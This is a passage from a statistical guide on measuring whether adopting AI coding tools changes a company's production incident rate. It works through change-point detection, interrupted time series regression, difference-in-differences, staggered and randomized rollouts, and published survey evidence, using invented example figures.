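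An uncertain baseline makes detection slower still. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves a version of the limit for when the distributions before and after the shift aren't fully known. The company then has to measure the information against the possible baseline most like the new data. If it knows only that its old average was between 15 and 17 incidents a week, it has to compare 20.8 with 17. The information falls to 0.40 a week, and the guide for case B rises from 8 weeks to about 13.

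### False-alarm guarantees with fewer assumptions

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a rule can control the average time between false alarms and still raise many early ones. For example, a rule that has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm in the first week, and otherwise waits 400 weeks, waits an average of about 200 weeks, but no company would want it. The paper also limits the chance of a false alarm by any fixed date. A company can do the same by checking how likely a false alarm is in the first quarter.

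The figures so far also assume Poisson counts. Recent anytime-valid methods, whose guarantees hold however often someone looks at the data, relax this assumption. These methods can be understood as betting. Each week the company places a new imaginary one-dollar bet that the rate has risen, at odds that are fair or worse if nothing has changed. It also bets again whatever its earlier bets have returned. If nothing has changed, the expected total after n weeks is at most n dollars. *E-detectors* (2022) defines a broad class of statistics with this property. If the company raises an alarm when the total reaches 200 dollars, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 200 weeks, because the expected total in dollars at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of weeks until then.

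The bets can be designed for a class of distributions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on one model. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the idea to cases where the user can't specify separate sets of "before" and "after" distributions. These methods usually raise an alarm somewhat later than a method that assumes the right model. That delay may be worth accepting for a company with overdispersed counts and a short history, but the company still has to check the method's assumptions about dependence between weeks.

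### Dating changes in past data

Retrospective methods divide a series into segments, each with its own constant rate. More segments always fit at least as well, so the usual approach adds a penalty for each change point and looks for the division with the lowest total:

total = cost of fit in each segment + β × number of change points

The cost is usually twice the negative log-likelihood. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced PELT, or pruned exact linear time, which finds the minimum without trying every division. Let F(t) be the lowest total for the first t weeks, and C(s, t) the cost of one segment from just after week s to week t. Then

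F(t) = the smallest value, over all earlier weeks s, of F(s) + C(s, t) + β

PELT works through the weeks in order. If F(s) + C(s, t) is at least F(t), then week s can never again be the best place for the most recent change, so PELT drops it. This makes computing time roughly proportional to the length of the series, provided change points keep occurring as the series grows. The speed is unnecessary for sixty weekly counts but might help with thousands of response-time series.

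Choosing the penalty β is harder. Two common choices are 2p, from Akaike's information criterion (AIC), and p × ln(n), from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where n is the number of weeks and p is the number of parameters that each change point adds. For a Poisson rate, p is two (the new rate and the date), so the penalties over 60 weeks are 4 and 8.2. If the first 50 weeks average 16 incidents and the next ten average 20.8, splitting the series there lowers the cost by about 10.8. This is more than either penalty, so both choices of β keep the change point.

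With a low penalty, PELT finds changes that aren't there. Suppose it searches 60 stable weeks for one change, and each segment must last at least nine weeks. A penalty of 4 then produces a false change point in roughly three series out of ten, and a penalty of 8.2 in about one out of twenty. The penalty has to be this high because PELT tries many dates. A test at one date chosen in advance needs a drop in cost of only 3.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the date is unknown, the critical values are "much larger", as Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks*. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, recommend simulation as often the simplest way to set the threshold. For this, the company can reuse the artificial stable histories it made to test the CUSUM.

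### How precisely the data can date a shift

In the nine-week example, week 3 fitted best, but week 4 was almost as good. If a change happened in those nine weeks, the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 28% for week 3, 24% for week 4 and 17% for week 1. Naming only week 3 would be correct here, but largely by luck.

A longer baseline hardly helps to date a shift. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that more data makes a shift easier to detect, but the precision of its date depends mainly on its size, because only the weeks near the change carry much information about when it happened. They also found that false change points cluster near the beginning and end of a series. This is a problem for a company that has just adopted AI tools, because it cares about the end of the series. Requiring a minimum segment length reduces the number of false change points but delays detection of real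 ones.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to estimate a range of dates for a change after an online detector raises an alarm. For each week up to the alarm, the method tests whether the data fit a change in that week, and it keeps the weeks that pass. It works with any detector, even if the company doesn't know how the detector works. But a 95% guarantee can apply only to alarms that follow a real change, because when an alarm is false, no past week is correct.

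The estimated size of a detected shift is also likely to be too large, because a shift is easier to detect when chance has exaggerated it. In simulations by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz where the test detected about half of the shifts, the average of 10,000 estimates was 62% too large. With four times as much data, the test detected more than 97% of the shifts, and the average estimate was 7.4% too large. A company can avoid most of this bias by estimating the size only from data collected in the weeks after the alarm, as long as it hasn't changed anything in response.

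### Slow ramps, busy seasons and clustered incidents

Most change-point methods assume a sudden step, but AI adoption is more likely to cause a gradual rise. Suppose the invented company has a stable year with 16 incidents a week, followed by a year in which the average climbs steadily to 20.8. The best-fitting single step comes about 19 weeks after the climb began. Someone looking for a cause in that month may blame a reorganisation, even though the AI tools that started the climb arrived more than four months earlier.

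Online detection can also miss a gradual change entirely. Constantly updating a control chart's baseline hides slow changes, and Browne (2022) explains in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* that change-point methods that keep re-estimating the normal rate have the same weakness. Browne's alternative estimates when a gradual change starts and stops, and how fast it moves. It detected gradual changes faster and more accurately in simulated data and in recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. But the user has to specify a plausible range of speeds in advance, and a company with no earlier adoption to learn from would have to guess.

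For many decisions the start date doesn't matter much. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) presents a test for whether a drifting average has moved from its earlier level by more than an amount the user considers important. The company might decide that it can tolerate one additional incident a week but not three. This test is probably the best match for gradual adoption, because it doesn't flag small drifts or assume that a slow change happened on a single date.

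Seasonal traffic can mislead these methods, as it can a CUSUM. A series that ends at New Year may show a change point in early November, when the busy season starts, and a company that introduced an AI agent in October could easily blame the agent. Using the same seasonal expected counts as for a CUSUM fixes this.

Overdispersion makes the penalty too weak. With the σz of 1.44 from the control-chart example, the variance is about twice the Poisson value, so chance differences in cost are also about twice as large. A penalty of 8.2 then prevents false detections no better than a penalty of 4 does with Poisson data, and the method will report a change in roughly three in ten stable series. Dividing the costs by 2.07 (σz squared) corrects this, but the ten bad weeks that earlier lowered the cost by 10.8 now lower it by only 5.2, so the method no longer reports them. A negative binomial model,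 which allows for clustering, is an alternative. *Segmentor3IsBack* (2012) found that such a model suits overdispersed counts if the amount of overdispersion is known, and offers a way to estimate it.

Dependence between neighbouring weeks has a similar effect. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) notes that such dependence generally increases false positives in methods that ignore it. But correcting for dependence that doesn't exist can hide small shifts. In simulations in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026), wrongly assuming even moderate dependence reduced their detection rate to nearly zero. The company should estimate the dependence from its baseline, after removing the seasonal pattern.

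### Results on real software data

Software companies already use change-point methods to find code changes that make their products slower. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of alerts at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's system compares 12 to 24 measurements before a code revision with 12 from that revision onwards, and raises an alert if the difference is large both statistically and in percentage terms. Of 3,912 groups of alerts, 12.5% were false and another 31.2% were unresolved. One false alert took an engineer about four working days to dismiss. In 6.8% of the groups, a person added an alert the system had missed.

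Eleven Mozilla engineers then marked the changes they saw in 174 series, and the researchers compared the results of 25 methods with the engineers' marks. For each method, the table shows the share of its reported changes that at least one engineer had also marked, and the share of the engineers' changes that it found.

| Method | Reported changes that engineers marked | Engineers' changes found |
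| --- | --- | --- |
| Mozilla's current method | 99% | 58% |
| Bayesian online detection, default settings | 58% | 80% |
| Bayesian online detection, tuned | 73% | 68% |
| Three of four retrospective methods agree | 86% | 75% |

Bayesian online detection was the best of the online methods, but even after tuning it scored lower overall than Mozilla's simple test. CUSUM did much worse. At its default settings, only 16.5% of its signals matched an engineer's mark. Besbes and colleagues attribute such results to sensitivity to the initial settings rather than to a basic weakness. Voting among retrospective methods gave the best balance, and a company could easily copy it by investigating only the shifts that several methods find within a few weeks of each other.

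In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on data from three large software systems, MongoDB, GraalVM and SAP HANA. The average accuracy score (F1, which combines the two shares in the table above and has a maximum of 1) was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. But they chose those settings using the correct answers, so 0.90 is an upper limit that no real user would reach. Binary segmentation, which finds the best single split and then splits each part again, scored best overall, although Killick and colleagues had found it clearly less accurate than PELT in simulations, where the true change points were known. Finding the exact optimum of a mathematical criterion evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with experts, who also disagreed with each other.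 At least one expert marked each of 5,815 change points, but all five who looked at a series agreed on only 618.

These studies measured speed repeatedly under controlled conditions. Weekly incident counts are sparser, and they also vary with the number of deployments and the probability that an incident is reported, so a company should expect lower accuracy. It can measure its own accuracy on the artificial histories after adding a 30% rise, as for the CUSUM.

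### A change point near the adoption date

If PELT finds that incidents rose within four weeks of the day the company bought its AI licences, the timing could still be a coincidence. One unrelated change at a random time in the year has about a 17% chance of falling inside that nine-week window. Uncertainty about the estimated date widens the window. The company also has several possible adoption dates, and an analyst who accepts a match with any of three has about three times as many chances to find a coincidental match.

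An analyst who searches many series is likely to find a change point near an adoption date by chance. Suppose the forty teams from the control-chart example track their five measures for 60 weeks, nothing changes anywhere, and the penalty gives a false change point in 5% of series. About ten of the 200 series will show one. If these are spread evenly over the dates the method allows, about two will fall within four weeks of an adoption date in the middle of the period. The chance of at least one is nearly 90% if the series are independent. Those two charts would look convincing if shown alone, so an analyst should always report how many series were searched.

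Adams and MacKay's example shows how naturally people read a cause into a date. They applied their method to British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, and marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on the chart. The law may well have saved lives, but the model used only the dates of the explosions. It would have given the same result if new ventilation or a move to safer coal seams had caused the change.

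A match is more informative if the company wrote down the series, the adoption date and the expected lag before looking at the data. Fixing the date in advance also removes the penalty for searching, so the improvement in fit needed to detect a shift falls from between 8 and 9 to 3.84, and the same data can reveal a smaller effect.

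## Estimating the effect of introducing AI tools

Once the company has fixed an adoption date, it can estimate how many incidents it would have had since then without the tools, and compare that with the actual number. The simplest way to make this estimate is an interrupted time series, which extends the baseline's level and trend past the adoption date.

### A regression with a break in it

For weekly counts, the usual model is a Poisson regression:

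log(expected incidents) = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × time since introduction + log(deployments)

"Time" is the number of weeks since the start of the records. "After" is 0 before the tools are introduced and 1 from then on. "Time since introduction" is 0 until the tools are introduced and the number of weeks since then afterward.

- b0 sets the failure rate at the start. For a rate of 2% it is ln(0.02), or about −3.9.
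- b1 is the trend that already existed. A value of 0.01 means that the failure rate was rising by 1% a week.
- b2 is the jump at the introduction. In case B it is 0.262, because e^0.262 is 1.3.
- b3 is the change in the weekly trend after the introduction.

The last term, log(deployments), is an offset, so it has no coefficient to estimate. Including it means the model estimates incidents per deployment. Without it, b2 in case B would be 0.73 instead of 0.262, because it would also include the rise in deployments from 500 to 800. To estimate the total effect on users, the analyst leaves the offset out.

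To get the projected path without AI, the company sets b2 and b3 to zero and keeps everything else the same. With a flat baseline of 2% and 800 deployments a week, the path is 16 incidents a week.

The b3 term has to count weeks from the introduction of the AI tools. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) originally contained a formula that counted from the start of the records. A corrigendum (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) replaced it because it could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. Suppose AI tools raise the failure rate by 10% at once and by another 1% in each later week, after a 26-week baseline. The original formula then gives a b2 of 0.095 − 26 × 0.01 = −0.165, which looks like an immediate 15% drop in the failure rate.

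The company should also decide in advance whether it expects a jump, a change of slope or both, and whether to allow for a lag. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing the shape from the outcome data, since the best fit may reflect noise. In their example, Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places, they modelled an immediate drop with no change of slope because earlier evidence suggested that the acute heart risk from smoke disappears quickly. For AI tools that engineers adopt over several months, a change of slope is more plausible.

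### Case B with 26 weeks on each side

Suppose the company has 26 weeks of records before the tools, with 260 incidents, and 26 weeks of case B, with about 541. The log rate ratio is 0.262. If the model has no trends, its standard error is

√(1/260 + 1/541) ≈ 0.076

so the estimate is about 3.5 standard errors above zero. Other models give the same estimate with very different uncertainty:

| Model | Standard error | 95% range for the rise in failure rate |
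| --- | --- | --- |
| No trends | 0.076 | 12% to 51% |
| No trends, variance twice the Poisson level | 0.11 | 5% to 60% |
| Separate trend on each side | 0.15 | −4% to 75% |
| Separate trends, variance twice the Poisson level | 0.21 | about −15% to 100% |

Allowing separate trends doubles the standard error, which leaves the result just short of significance at the 5% level. If the model also accounts for overdispersion, a difference this large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

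Including trends makes the estimate of b2 less precise, because b2 then compares the ends of two fitted lines, and data determine the end of a line less precisely than its middle. The projection also becomes less precise the further it extends. In the first week after the introduction, the 95% range for the projected average is 12.5 to 20.5 incidents. By the 26th week it is 8.5 to 30, so even an average of 20.8 would fall well within it.

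Dropping the trends is risky because a slow drift can look like case B. If the failure rate rose by 1% a week all year for some unrelated reason, its average would be about 30% higher in the second half of the year than in the first. A 26-week baseline can't rule out such a drift, because the standard error of the weekly trend is 0.8 percentage points. With a 52-week baseline, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the company would probably notice the drift.

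### How early an estimate is possible

If the company can defend a flat baseline, it needs the following number of weeks after the introduction for an 80% chance of distinguishing case B from no effect:

| | 26-week baseline | 52-week baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson variance | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Twice that variance | about 90 weeks | 20 weeks |

Adding older records therefore helps more than waiting longer after adoption. A company with overdispersed counts and half a year of history would have to wait nearly two years, while one with a full year of history would have to wait less than five months. If the model includes separate trends before and after adoption, the company needs about 68 weeks of data in each period, or 136 with twice the variance.

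The CUSUM detects case B in about seven weeks on Poisson data, so the alarm will usually come well before a trustworthy estimate of the effect. The company will therefore have to take its first precautions without that estimate.

Published guidance on study length can make detection look easier than it is for incident counts, because it may assume less variable data. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) gives the example of a medical practice that introduces an AI transcription program and wants to know whether billing rises. The practice would need 34 weeks in total for an 80% chance of detecting the expected change in trend. The paper's main simulations use a series with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, whereas incident counts with the same average would have a standard deviation of at least 3.2. Even with the less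 variable data, 10 periods gave unreliable results. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* provides programs for Poisson and negative binomial counts, which suit incidents better.

A large estimated effect can still be due to chance. *Platform evaluation and lessons learned with IT-supported patient recruitment* compared weekly enrolments in clinical trials before and after the introduction of recruitment software. The estimated increase was 79%, but the 95% range ran from a 20% fall to a fourfold rise. It would be equally wrong to conclude that the software had no effect, a mistake that *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* warns about in small studies. A company with an estimate this uncertain should report the whole range, especially to anyone who hopes AI has had no effect on reliability.

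### The weeks of transition

The model includes a sudden jump at adoption, but people rarely take up a tool all at once. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes two ways to handle this. The analyst can give the transition period its own segment, between "before" and "after", or leave it out. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after developers' first recorded AI chats, and left out the month of adoption.

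Suppose use of the tools at the invented company grows steadily over the first eight weeks. If the analyst keeps those weeks and fits a model without trends, the estimated rise is about 25% instead of 30%. Dropping those weeks corrects the estimate and raises the standard error only from 0.076 to 0.081. In the model with separate trends, however, the analyst then has to project the baseline across an eight-week gap, and the standard error at the end of the gap is 0.21 instead of 0.15. The company should set the length of the transition from usage logs, without looking at incidents, so that it can't choose the gap that gives the answer it prefers.

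### Seasons and dependent weeks

The 26-week periods before and after the tools arrive cover different halves of the year. If the tools arrive in July and heavier traffic raises incidents by 20% in November and December, the "after" average will be about 7% too high because of traffic. The regression can adjust for this with a term for each month or a smooth yearly wave, but estimating either takes at least two years of data, as with the seasonal counts for a CUSUM.

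Dependence between neighbouring weeks makes the standard errors too small. If 40% of each week's deviation carries over into the next, the correct standard error for the model without trends is about 0.115, not 0.076. Linden uses Newey–West standard errors, a common correction for this carry-over. *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series* instead adds to the Poisson model a hidden disturbance that partly persists from week to week. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that in many health datasets, little dependence remains once the model accounts for the seasons, so the analyst should check for dependence after making that adjustment.

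To correct for overdispersion, the analyst multiplies the standard error by the square root of the variance ratio. After this correction, the Italian example still showed a clear fall in hospital admissions for acute heart problems, of 11% with a range of roughly 5% to 16%. But that series had 59 months with 600 to 1,100 admissions each, whereas the company in case B has about 90 incidents a month.

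### Teams without the tools

If a reorganisation happens in the same month that AI tools are introduced, the regression cannot separate their effects. Comparison with teams that have not yet received the tools can help, because the reorganisation affects those teams too. Suppose half the teams get AI tools and the other half don't, and each half made 250 deployments a week in the baseline period.

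| | 26 weeks before | 26 weeks after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams with the tools | 130 of 6,500 (2.0%) | 297 of 10,400 (2.86%) | 1.43 |
| Teams without | 130 of 6,500 (2.0%) | 143 of 6,500 (2.2%) | 1.10 |

In the teams with the tools, the failure rate rose by 43% after adoption. Something else, perhaps better recording, seems to have raised the failure rate by 10% everywhere. Dividing 1.43 by 1.10 gives 1.30, so the estimated effect of the tools is a 30% rise. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate because it subtracts one change from another (here on the log scale).

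The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups' failure rates would have changed in the same proportion without AI. Trends can be parallel in ratios but not in differences. If one group starts at 1% and the other at 3%, a 10% relative increase in both raises them to 1.1% and 3.3%. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap widens by 0.2 percentage points. Ratios are usually more natural for incident rates.

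The estimate's standard error is 0.16, about the same as in the model with separate trends, because each group has fewer incidents and the calculation uses four noisy numbers. The comparison helps avoid mistaking company-wide changes for an effect of the AI tools, but it requires about as much additional data as allowing for a trend.

The obvious check is whether the two groups' failure rates moved together during the baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) developed a formal test in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, but they point out that the assumption can't be tested for the period after the introduction, when it matters. The check is also weak with so few incidents. A drift of 1% a week between the groups' failure rates would alone produce an effect the size of case B, and a 26-week baseline would probably not reveal it.

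*Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) uses simulations to test several ways of adding a comparison group. The most robust approach subtracted one group's series from the other's and fitted a model with a jump and a flexible curve over time to the difference. It had little bias even when the groups' earlier trends differed. For incident rates, the equivalent is the weekly ratio of the two groups' rates, but the company would need to combine several weeks at a time because a team may have no incidents in some weeks.

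### Building a comparison

If no other team closely resembles the adopting team, it can be compared with a synthetic control, which is an average of several teams without the tools, weighted to follow the adopting team's baseline as closely as possible. For example, if the adopting team's baseline failure rate is 2.4%, the average might give 60% weight to a team at 2% and 40% to a team at 3%. After adoption, the weighted average estimates what the adopting team's failure rate would have been without the tools.

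Many mixtures can match a single average, so the weights are believable only if the mixture also follows the variation over a long baseline. An average team at the invented company has 1.25 incidents a week, so most of its variation is chance, and weights that reproduce it will predict nothing. The method suits measures with thousands of events, such as failed user requests.

To judge whether the result could be due to chance, the analyst repeats the calculation for each of the other teams as if it had adopted AI on the same date. If the real adopter's gap is larger than all the others, it may reflect a real effect. But with one adopter among eight teams, the adopter would have a one-in-eight chance of showing the largest gap even if AI had no effect.

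The company can also compare change-related incidents with incidents that AI coding tools shouldn't cause, such as power cuts, hardware faults or outages at a telephone supplier. If the company also records 10% more of these after introducing the tools, the likely explanation is a change in recording or in the business, and the analyst can divide the later count of change-related incidents by 1.10 before comparing it with the earlier count. Lopez Bernal and colleagues call this kind of comparison series a control outcome. These incidents must go through the same reporting process as change-related ones, and AI must not affect them. An agent that repairs hardware faults before anyone opens a ticket would spoil the comparison, as would a shortage of computing capacity caused by AI demand.

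### When teams adopt at different times

In most companies, some teams get the tools months before others. For a long time, the standard way to analyze such a staggered rollout was a two-way fixed-effects regression, which has a term for each team, a term for each period and a single coefficient for having the tools. Its estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows with use.

Suppose the tools raise a team's failure rate by 0.2 percentage points in the first quarter of use and by 1 point in the second, and nothing else changes.

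| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A, tools from quarter 2 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Team B, tools from quarter 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The regression averages two comparisons. From quarter 1 to quarter 2, team A's rate rises by 0.2 points more than team B's, which is a correct estimate of the tools' effect. From quarter 2 to quarter 3, team B adopts the tools and its rate rises by 0.2 points, while team A's rises by 0.8. Because the regression uses team A as the comparison group, it gives an estimate that adoption lowered team B's rate by 0.6 points. The average of the two estimates is −0.2, so the tools appear to make changes safer even though they made both teams' changes riskier.

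*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) calls the second comparison "forbidden" because its comparison group had already adopted the tools. Adding a third team that never gets the tools and stays at 2% raises the regression's estimate to 0.2. This estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true average of 0.47 over the three team-quarters with AI.

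Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. For teams that adopted in period g, the effect in period t is

(their change from period g−1 to t) − (the same change among teams without the tools)

The comparison teams can be ones that never adopt or ones that have not adopted yet. In the three-team example, this gives 0.2 and 1.0 for team A and 0.2 for team B, and the analyst averages the three values. Another new method, imputation, fits the team and period terms using only data from teams and periods without AI. It then predicts the failure rate each adopting team would have had without AI and subtracts that prediction from the actual rate. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied both methods to open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor.

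To measure how often the choice of method matters, Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with the group-by-group method and 12.0% with imputation, partly because of noise. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at no more than 2.4%. Standard errors were also larger with the newer methods, on average by 40% for group-by-group and 9% for imputation.

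*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise with papers from business journals and found sign changes in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. Sign changes were more common in studies where every unit eventually adopted. The sample is much smaller, about 30 papers, but those studies resemble AI adoption more closely. Nearly every team will soon have the tools, and the effect probably changes as engineers gain experience. A company should use one of the newer methods and keep at least two teams without AI for as long as it can.

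The newer methods' default error estimates are unreliable when there are few teams. Karim and colleagues assigned imaginary policies, whose true effect was zero, to US states. With eight states, the default test found an effect in 18% to 30% of trials, when it should have done so in 5%. They recommend the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one state (or team) at a time, re-estimates the effect and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. It reduced the false findings to between 4% and 9% of trials. The method requires at least two teams in each group of adopters and two without the tools, because otherwise some effects can't be estimated when a team is left out.

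### Teams that adopt because they are struggling

All of these methods give wrong estimates if a team's incidents influence when it adopts AI tools. An average team at the invented company has about 16 incidents a quarter. Suppose one team has 24, and its manager asks for AI tools to relieve the pressure. One of the eight teams has a count that high by chance about once a year. The next quarter, the team will probably have about 16 incidents even if the tools have no effect, and the tools will seem to have reduced incidents by a third. If the tools raised the failure rate by 30%, the team would have about 21 incidents, which would still look like a 12% improvement.

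Strain can also bias the estimate the other way. If a team is overloaded because it has just taken over an old payment system, its failure rate may keep rising with or without AI, and the estimate will wrongly include that rise as an effect of the tools. Teams that adopt early may also differ in other ways. Fang and colleagues found heavier AI use in smaller and less mature projects.

One remedy is to compare early adopters only with teams that adopt later, since both wanted the tools. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) cites a study of social security office closures in which local conditions predicted whether an office would close but not when. The comparison doesn't help if the teams that had the worst quarter adopt first. The company should therefore record why each team adopted when it did, and exclude from the baseline any quarter that prompted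 a team to request the tools.

Teams may also change their behaviour before the tools arrive. A team that postpones difficult changes until it has an AI agent will have an unusually good last month of baseline data and an unusually bad first month with the agent.

### Effects that spread to other teams

Teams without AI tools use code from teams that have them. If a team with AI tools breaks a shared login service, five other teams may record incidents. This raises the comparison group's failure rate, so difference-in-differences removes part of the harm from the estimate. In the earlier table, the failure rate of teams without the tools rose 10%. If that rise came from better recording, the tools raised the failure rate by 30%. If it came entirely from shared services that the adopters broke, the tools raised the adopters' failure rate by 43% and the other teams' rate by 10%.

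The company can reduce this problem by assigning each incident to the team whose change caused it. That handles the broken login service, but not the extra reviewing that engineers without the tools must do because of other teams' AI-written changes. Engineers in the comparison group are also likely to use AI through personal accounts, which makes the two groups more alike and the estimated effect smaller.

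Medical researchers who expect a treatment's effects to spill over between patients assign whole hospitals or wards to the treatment instead of individual patients. The equivalent for AI tools is to introduce them on the same date to teams that share services and reviewers. Larger groups contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them to compare.

### A staged rollout in random order

If the company has not yet given everyone the tools, it can avoid most of the selection problem by randomising the order in which teams get them. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* considers the design justified when an organisation wants the benefits of the change and has to introduce it in phases anyway. That fits a company with too few training staff to introduce the tools everywhere at once. Delaying some teams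 purely for measurement would be harder to justify if everyone already knew that the tools helped.

With eight teams, the company lists the four that deploy most often (A to D) and the other four (E to H), then draws one from each list for every step. One possible draw gives this schedule:

| Teams | Weeks 1–26 | Weeks 27–34 | Weeks 35–42 | Weeks 43–50 | Weeks 51–58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
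| C and F | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| A and H | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| D and E | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| B and G | – | – | – | – | AI |

Within each eight-week period up to week 50, the analyst compares teams that have the tools with teams that don't. Because the draw was random, any difference beyond chance is due to the tools or to something that came with them, such as the training.

The random order also allows a test that doesn't assume incidents follow a Poisson distribution. The analyst recalculates the estimate for each of the 576 orders that could have been drawn, using the real incident data but pretending that the teams had adopted in that order. If the tools had no effect on any team, the estimate for the real order is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability that it is among the 28 largest is just under 5%.

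Random timing also allows more precise estimates. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole baseline difference between two groups, though part of it is due to chance. Roth and Sant'Anna instead use the data to choose what fraction to subtract. When they applied this method to a training programme that Chicago police officers had received in random order, their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They could rule out a reduction in complaints of more than 13%, whereas the previous limit was 33%. If the order isn't random, this method could mistake an existing difference between teams for an effect of AI.

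Randomising the rollout doesn't increase the number of incidents, which limits how precise the estimate can be. If the effect is constant and the counts are Poisson, a standard analysis of this schedule has a standard error of about 0.15 by week 50. Case B would still be a borderline result, and the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it were about 50% or larger. The last eight weeks reduce the standard error only to 0.14, because every team has the tools by then. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, that additional periods at the end help very little, while additional baseline periods often help substantially. The company may already have data for more baseline periods in its archive.

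Allowing the effect to change over time makes the trial less sensitive. In their calculations, the trial commonly needed 1.5 to 3 times as many participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. Early effects are much easier to estimate than late ones, because every group has a first few weeks with the tools but only the first group uses them for long. In a design with eight steps, estimating the effect in the sixth period of use required 36 people per group in each period, compared with 6 for the first period of use. If the company cares most about the effect after a year, it would do better to give four randomly chosen teams the tools at once and make the other four wait.

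The company also has to decide whether to model the effect as depending on how long engineers have had the tool or on the calendar date. The effect can change as engineers learn to use the tool, and it can change for everyone at once when the supplier replaces the underlying model for all customers on one day. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) found that modeling the wrong kind of time dependence can even give an estimate with the wrong sign. AI tools probably involve both kinds. The company should keep the same model version until week 50 if the supplier allows it, and otherwise log the date of every update.

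Some teams will not follow the schedule. The analyst should still use the start dates the company drew, even for a team that started late or barely used the tools, because a team's reasons for delay may be related to its incidents. The result is the effect of offering the tools, which is usually what the company has to decide on. If severe incidents make it unsafe to continue, the company should postpone the next step for all the waiting teams. Postponing it only for the teams that seem fragile would keep them in the comparison group and make the tools look safer than they are.

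## What studies of AI coding tools have found so far

Only two of the main sources on AI coding tools cover production failures. DORA surveys people about how often their deployments fail, and *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), from the analytics firm Faros AI, uses incident records from the firm's customers. The other studies measure code, tests or the effort of changing a program, all of which can get worse without causing an outage.

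### Two DORA surveys

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more delivery instability and 1.5% less throughput. The drop in throughput surprised many people, who had expected AI to improve it.

The next survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and had nearly 5,000 respondents. This time, people who used AI more reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability. The instability score combines the change fail rate with the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that are unplanned and result from a production incident. Of the ten outcomes in the survey, only individual effectiveness was more strongly associated with AI adoption than instability was.

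No one can tell from the two surveys whether the problem grew or shrank, because in 2025 the researchers switched to standardised effects, which express a difference in standard deviations. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget that the numbers are "relative". A company can't convert a fraction of a standard deviation in a survey score into additional failures per thousand deployments.

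Both surveys rely on respondents' impressions of how often their deployments fail, and such impressions can be badly wrong. DORA cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

The survey's measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. A developer whose AI-written changes keep failing will probably trust AI less and so score as a lower adopter, which would hide some of the harm. The bias could also go the other way if people who look after fragile systems turn to AI because they are overloaded. A survey taken at one time can't separate these possibilities.

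Most respondents (59%) said AI had improved their code quality, and only 10% said it had made it worse. Google Cloud (2025), which runs the programme, attributes the instability to the volume of changes, which overwhelms teams that lack strong automated testing and fast feedback. But in case A the change failure rate stayed the same when volume rose, so this explanation works only if higher volume also makes each deployment riskier, for example through hurried reviews or larger releases.

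DORA found that instability was associated with worse product performance and more burnout, and that these associations were no weaker where AI adoption was higher. It was testing some people's argument that instability matters less when teams can fix things faster.

The survey is also getting old. In mid-2025, 61% of its respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, in which it makes changes without direct oversight. By spring 2026, a majority of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used agents at work.

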